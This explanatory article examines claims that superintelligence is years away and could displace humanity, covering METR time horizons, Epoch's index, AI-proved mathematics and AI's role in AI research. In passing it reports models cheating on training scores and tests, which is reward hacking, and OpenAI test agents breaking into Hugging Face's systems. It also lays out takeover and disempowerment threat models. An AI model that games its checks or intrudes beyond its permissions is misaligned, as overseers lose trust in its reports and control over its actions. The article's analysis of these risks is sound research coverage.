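# Superintelligence within years, and whether it would put humanity under evolutionary pressure

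## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some AI researchers expect it within a few years. Some of them also expect that such systems would have interests that conflict with ours, and would displace us roughly as a better-adapted species displaces a weaker one. Others think superintelligence is decades away, or see no reason why a very capable machine should behave like a rival species. The claims about timing and danger rest on different reasons, and a person can accept either without the other, though public discussion tends to combine them.

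### Superintelligence, AGI and timelines

Later definitions of superintelligence closely follow one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including creative work in science, wisdom and skill with people. Bostrom left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

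CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* includes two newer descriptions of superintelligence. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, defines it almost as Bostrom does, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gives the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined. Such a cluster would clearly meet the petition's definition, but a much less capable system could too.

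Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead forecasts "powerful AI", meaning systems at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats that as a forecast of AGI. An AI could meet the newspaper's definition years before it met Anthropic's. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and a date is nearly useless without that level.

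### How developers train AI, and what misalignment means

Today's leading systems are large neural networks, which developers build in two main stages. In pretraining, they run a huge amount of text through the network and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting network has wide knowledge but is not yet trained for a particular task. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks such as repairing a program or answering a question, and a person, an automatic test or another AI model scores each attempt. The training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and over many rounds the system gets good at whatever earns a high score.

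Training shapes the system's goals, rather than a programmer writing them in line by line, and the score used in training is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a coding system earns points whenever its program passes a set of tests, it can earn them by writing a good program or by tampering with the tests. This kind of failure, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, is called misalignment. "Goal" here means whatever the system's behaviour consistently steers towards, and implies nothing about inner experience.

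Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human ratings, thinks the failure is already visible. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Alignment is the opposite of this failure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, sums up Christiano's idea of alignment as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it".

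### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that bibliographies date to 1965 or 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

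Some later accounts drop that proviso. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute that has worked on this risk for decades, quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A few years later, Bostrom used estimates of the brain's processing power and the growth of computer hardware to argue that superhuman AI would come in the first third of this century. Good's date has passed without such a machine, but the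 periods Vinge and Bostrom gave have not ended.

### What counts as arrival

Two people who say superintelligence will arrive in 2028 may mean different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI on his blog thezvi, lists half a dozen events a forecaster might be predicting, from the arrival of a system with a particular ability to the death of every human.

An early milestone on such lists is automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes this milestone as a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The group's earlier *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also includes a narrower milestone, the full automation of coding. A system could reach either milestone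 and still be bad at other work, such as law.

Outperforming people at all desk work is a much broader achievement. Lifland and colleagues use the term top-expert-dominating AI for a system that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar jobs. This comes close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. An AI that reasons better than every chemist would still need laboratories, factories and permits before its work changed anyone's life, and the delay could be short or long.

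Loss of human control is the vaguest milestone. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes an AI takeover as AI overpowering governments and making the decisions humans used to make. Mowshowitz separates a visible takeover from a possibly earlier point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. People might pass that point and still appear to be in charge. In November 2026, Eli Lifland wrote that he feared humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder, such as gradual disempowerment.

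Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks we are already in the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as a period when science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of the results. This claim is about human understanding, so it could be true even if people still held all the power.

### The argument, premise by premise

The whole argument has five premises:

1. AI abilities are growing fast, and will go on doing so for at least a few more years.
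2. AI systems will soon do AI research as well as the people who do it now.
3. That will speed progress up, because better AI will help to build better AI still.
4. The resulting systems may have goals opposed to ours.
5. In a conflict or a competition with humans, those systems could prevail.

The process in the third premise is recursive self-improvement. Some writers, including in The Indian Express, use the term only for AI that builds its successor without human involvement. A looser sense also includes AI that only helps its developers. An intelligence explosion is the strong case, in which progress keeps accelerating until years' worth takes months or less. Someone can accept that AI speeds up research and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

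Few people dispute or accept the five as a block, and different conclusions need different ones.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| AI will soon take over AI research | 1 and 2 |
| Superintelligence will arrive within years | 1, 2 and 3; or 1 alone, if growth is fast enough without help from automated research |
| Superintelligence would endanger humanity whenever it arrived | 4 and 5 |
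| Superintelligence will endanger humanity within years | All five, with the same exception for unaided growth |
| People could lose power although no AI turns against them | 5, in its competitive form, at whatever date capable enough AI arrives |

The word "may" in the premise about goals matters. CBS News reported that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone with a figure near 10% accepts that the systems may turn out hostile but still thinks humanity will probably survive. Believing that hostile goals are far from certain is therefore consistent with Hubinger's estimate.

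The early arrival of superintelligence doesn't imply conflict between it and humanity, and such conflict doesn't imply early arrival. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the companies are failing to control their systems, but he also considers what would happen if they succeeded. In that case, he thinks, superintelligences would obey a handful of people, and power would be more concentrated than ever before. Most of humanity might find that outcome terrible, but the struggle would be among humans.

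One can also argue that there is a risk of conflict without claiming that superintelligence will arrive soon. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was formerly known, said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur. It worried that humans need scarce resources to survive, and that AI systems indifferent to us might use those resources for something else. If that reasoning is sound, it applies whether the machine is built in 2028 or 2100.

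Current disagreements show the same separation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They also disagree about how well future AIs would treat us and how much weight to give the fact that present ones mostly seem nice, and they could still disagree about this if Erdil expected an earlier date.

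The date can still change how likely a conflict is. For a given period, the probability that misaligned AI defeats humanity is a product:

P(arrival) × P(opposed goals, given arrival in that period) × P(AI prevails, given both).

For illustration, if each factor were one half, the result would be one in eight. The conditions inside the brackets matter because the other two factors can depend on the date. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so an early date leaves less time for repairs and raises the factor for opposed goals. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one half if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes they will do better. A slow and careful route could make the same machine safer. A forecaster who changes the date therefore has a reason to reconsider the other two factors, though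 the new date alone does not determine them.

### Three meanings of "evolutionary pressure"

Comparisons with evolution run all through this debate, and they refer to at least three different processes.

Selection among AI systems comes closest to natural selection as Darwin described it. Selection pressure is any condition that makes some variants persist or be copied more than others because of their traits. AI models come in variants, and companies keep and build on those that perform well and sell. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous design. This could happen well before superintelligence, and without malice. If he is right about the trade-off, such competition is one way the premise about opposed goals could come true. If safety instead makes products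 more useful, the same market pressure would favour safer designs.

Competition between AI systems and humans resembles ecological competition, in which two species depend on the same limited resource. Here the resource might be energy, land, income or political influence. Christiano fears AI systems so capable that "humans would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. People might also lose such a competition without an uprising, a possibility named in the title of the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode with David Duvenaud, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* (2025). Firms and governments could hand over one task after another because machines did each of them better, until human consent no longer mattered much.

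The phrase can also mean pressure on humans themselves to change. Part of Vinge's essay is about what he called intelligence amplification, which means closer links between people and computers, such as mixed teams in chess tournaments. He thought this was a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. In a looser sense, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species". Natural selection on human genes takes generations, so if superintelligence is only years away, any useful adaptation would have to come from technology, institutions or habits.

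Evidence for one of these processes is not evidence for the others. A company that retires its weaker models is selecting among AI systems, but that alone does not mean that humans are losing out to AI. An accountant who retrains because of AI is under pressure to change, even if the software has no goals of its own.

### Why the question became urgent in autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

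The mood changed most sharply in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Within a week, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. Later that month, Christiano warned of a possible takeover.

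Mother Jones reported that the idea of AI overthrowing a government within months was still an outlier view, and that even people who worry about AI takeover mostly thought such extreme risks were a few years away. A study published by OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in the rate at which the company's models were improving.

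## Projecting measured AI progress forward

The claim that AI will keep improving fast rests mainly on extrapolation. Researchers score successive models on a common scale and extend the trend. The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

### How METR measures a time horizon

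METR starts by timing people on self-contained tasks. It has more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark each one as passed or failed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, who are asked to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours.

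METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, along with software that lets the model run commands and use tools. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it passed by cheating, and correct the scores.

The last step is to fit a curve to success rate against task length. Models usually complete the shortest tasks and fail the longest, so METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

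Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. On the kind of curve METR uses, its odds of success double each time the task length halves, from 1 to 1 at 16 hours to 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1 (80%) at 4 hours. On the same curve, it has a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task and reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

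The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long an AI agent takes to do it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The human times also come from people new to the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an experienced team member might do the same work much faster.

These are METR's figures for some leading models:

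| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its task set. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or about once every four and a half months.

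METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

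### From 16 hours to a year

A model with a 16-hour horizon is about seven doublings away from year-long tasks. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, and seven doublings is a factor of 128. In its January analysis, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates are close to four months.

A projection that requires a higher success rate starts from a shorter task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, nine doublings short of a work-year.

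| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At four months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 7 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 4 hours, 80% success | 9 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 4.8 years |

Counted from March 2026, the projected dates range from late 2027 to the start of 2031. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% adds two doublings, which delays the date by six months on the fastest trend and thirteen months on the slowest. The choice of trend matters more, since it moves the 50% date by two years.

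The forecast date for a year's work depends on how many hours count as a year. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox starts from a 12-hour horizon and a seven-month doubling time, and expects models to manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. These dates fit a year of 8,760 clock hours. With a 2,000-hour work-year, the same method puts a year's work about fifteen months earlier.

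Fox suggests that a model with a year-long horizon might be able to solve any problem a human can solve in the same field, because people could split larger problems into pieces of a year or less. This isn't trivial, because METR's definition doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems, which a thousand people could do side by side, as a thousand-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

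These projections all assume a constant doubling time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Some researchers expect growth to become faster than exponential. Their reason, as Todd gives it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One of his readers replied that junior programmers who can finish a feature that takes several weeks can't necessarily lead a project lasting years.

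Forecasts made with this method have been both too low and too high. A researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that their median forecast in January 2026 was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by May METR had estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Todd, working from Anthropic's own capabilities index, expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% horizon of around 6 hours, 50% longer than the figure Naam gives.

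### Epoch's index and whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives each model one score that combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions (37, by Todd's count). Combining them helps when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models answer nearly all its questions correctly and their results no longer show which model is better. An old benchmark may be too easy for this year's models, and its replacement too hard for models from three years ago.

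Epoch gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built on this principle:

P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is two units higher is right 88% of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the recorded results. Because some models have taken both easy and hard tests, all the models end up on one scale.

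Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A point has no meaning on its own, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to an Epoch analysis of data up to December 2025. Epoch's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By the rule of thumb, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, which is close to the middle column of the projection table. Their agreement is only modest support, because both measures draw heavily on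 coding ability and so share some of their evidence.

In April 2026 Epoch tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This guards against picking a flexible curve that fits the past well but predicts badly.

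| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch's capabilities index | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| Epoch's combined mathematics index | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems | No acceleration; one straight line fitted best |

On the three measures that accelerated, two separate lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

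WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suspects that developers have not trained models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the same benchmark into task lengths and likewise finds that a single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026, though its figures for how long the tasks would take humans are guesses generated by language models.

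The pattern looks more like the effect of one invention than of steadily compounding growth. If so, the faster rate could last as long as developers keep finding gains in reasoning training, and another speed-up would need another invention. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks. Computers can check the answers to these tasks, so developers can train models on huge numbers of scored attempts.

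### Mathematics in autumn 2026

This kind of training has gone furthest in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By 20 November mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

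On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred more results at once. Counts range from 377 in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) to 706 in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Roberts reported in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that the results varied in quality and that some of the papers were wrong enough to need correction or withdrawal.

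The result that drew the most attention concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part one half, except for some well-understood ones at the negative even integers. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is only that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is one. Number theorists have since worked through the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that it introduced no new concepts but linked known ones in unexpected ways.

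On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. It was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library declared full confidence in it. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

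1. The statement of the hypothesis is the one that experts had already vetted for the library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof itself.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that having a variety of checkers matters because any one of them might contain a bug, but different programs are unlikely to share the same bug.

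Researchers at Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT have reported favourable results from their own checks, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein is also writing an explanation for human readers. A 265-page draft dated 22 November still had gaps.

Machines have therefore checked the proof's logic about as well as they can, but no one yet fully understands the argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize. The prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians are also examining a separate 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote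 without AI.

Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. These misses are a reason to doubt confident claims that a hard intellectual task is decades beyond AI.

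They are weaker evidence about a work-year of ordinary research. Nobody can place the Riemann hypothesis on METR's chart, because no person had finished the task, so it had no human completion time. Alpöge also steered Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Understanding AI says the ability involved may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and a model that can solve the hardest problems there might still struggle to plan a wedding.

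### Weak points in the extrapolation

The newest points on METR's chart are the least certain. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure, so a horizon of 12 hours would have been consistent with the data. Mythos Preview nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Todd puts the longest task at 30 hours. Scores also change when the tasks change. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's older measurements, well below its figure in the January table. A constant error of this kind would shift the projected date by only a few months.

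In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid rise after GPT-4 may reflect that easy range. But outside that range, Fithian found that each doubling added roughly the same difficulty, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025. Horizons then grew from 1 hour to at least 16 in little more than a year, doubling every three to four months.

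Cheating can double a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model with an apparent 16-hour horizon passes two thirds of 8-hour tasks, but a quarter of those passes come from exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Without those passes, its success rate at 8 hours is one half, so its horizon is 8 hours rather than 16. If newer models cheat more often and reviewers miss some of it, the error grows over time and makes the trend look steeper than it is.

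A larger problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and isn't scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a test. For one task in its November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

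Naam tried to measure the gap with data on how AI companies use their own models. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A constant gap would only delay the projection. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 15 months if each takes 89 days, or 20 months if each takes four months. Naam answers that the gap is widening, because the horizon on real work is growing more slowly.

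The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support each side. Estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to those two bands gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

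This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the pattern is real, though, AI is getting much better at succeeding sometimes but only slightly better at succeeding reliably. This split barely appeared in METR's benchmark, where the 50% and 80% trends were very similar. Occasional success is very useful for work that is easy to check, like a proof in Lean. For work that is hard to check, the 80% figure is the better guide, and on these numbers it supports a much later date than the table does.

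Developers also spent fast-growing amounts of money and computing power on larger models and longer training runs, so the measured trend includes the effect of that growth. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. Todd suspects that Mythos Preview came from an unusually large increase in training compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large, and a developer cannot repeat an increase like that every few months.

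If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples each year, a run will cost $27 billion after three years and $243 billion after five. At some point companies won't be able to find the money, or to get enough chips and electricity. Todd noted in spring 2026 that the price of renting computing power, which normally falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months.

Revenue has so far grown quickly enough to support more spending. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Faster progress can also come from sources other than more compute. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up it found at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

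How much a spending limit matters depends on which trend is right. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, investors would have to keep increasing spending for less than two years after Mythos Preview for AI to reach a horizon of one work-year at 50% success. If it doubles every 196 days, they would have to do so for nearly four years, or almost five to reach the same horizon at 80% success.

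## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI can keep improving after spending stops growing if researchers get more out of each chip and each hour of work. AI companies now use their own models for this, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures on how much it helps. Some figures are counts of tasks that an AI agent finished alone, and others are researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work. Both can rise without the models improving any faster, so the pace of improvement has to be measured separately.

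### What AI agents do in a research lab

Epoch AI divides the work of AI researchers into six phases. In September 2026, OpenAI used that scheme to sort the work its staff give to coding agents, AI models that can write programs, run them and act on the results. On 18 November, OpenAI followed up with success rates for particular kinds of task.

| Phase | What it includes | What agents did at OpenAI |
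|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on and where to put resources | Very little; high-level planning was a tiny share of their output |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Some; researchers credited people with most of the main ideas |
| Build | Code and datasets | Finished 43% of infrastructure tasks, 29% of tasks on training and testing environments, and 25% of tasks on code for serving models |
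| Run | Training runs and hardware | Finished 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of launches |
| Analyse | Results of experiments | Finished 58% of tasks |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and status reports | Finished 69% of tasks |

The rates for infrastructure, analysis and communication cover August to October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Agents also successfully handled 72% of technical questions. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours.

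For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. If those sessions were mostly failures, the true success rates were lower than reported. TechRadar also notes that work an agent appears to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Across all kinds of work, OpenAI estimates that agents' unaided success on tasks of two to eight hours at least doubled between March and October. This could understate the gain if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, or overstate it if they learned which tasks suit agents. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

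OpenAI's researchers now use agents far more than they did in spring. Before June, agents in the research organisation worked fewer total hours than the human staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day in August and $2,400 in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, and doubling agent hours may not double the number of useful results.

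People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November study, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

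Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. A further run on one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models now. But the outcome fits OpenAI's experience that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging it.

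Anthropic uses an R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

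### Why researchers' own estimates mislead

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in code they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and experts had forecast savings of 38% to 39%, according to METR's summary as reproduced by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. After the trial the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

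The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it doesn't apply to current models. METR now thinks AI does speed programmers up, but its follow-up couldn't measure the gain reliably. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that many developers won't work without AI any more, so METR can't form a proper comparison group. If developers also keep the tasks AI would help with most out of the trial, it will underestimate the benefit. Time spent per task has also become a poor measure, because the way people work with AI has changed. For example, someone who supervises four agents at once has no obvious way to divide their time between the tasks.

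METR doesn't put much weight on surveys, though they are easier to run. In May, reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model were saying in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

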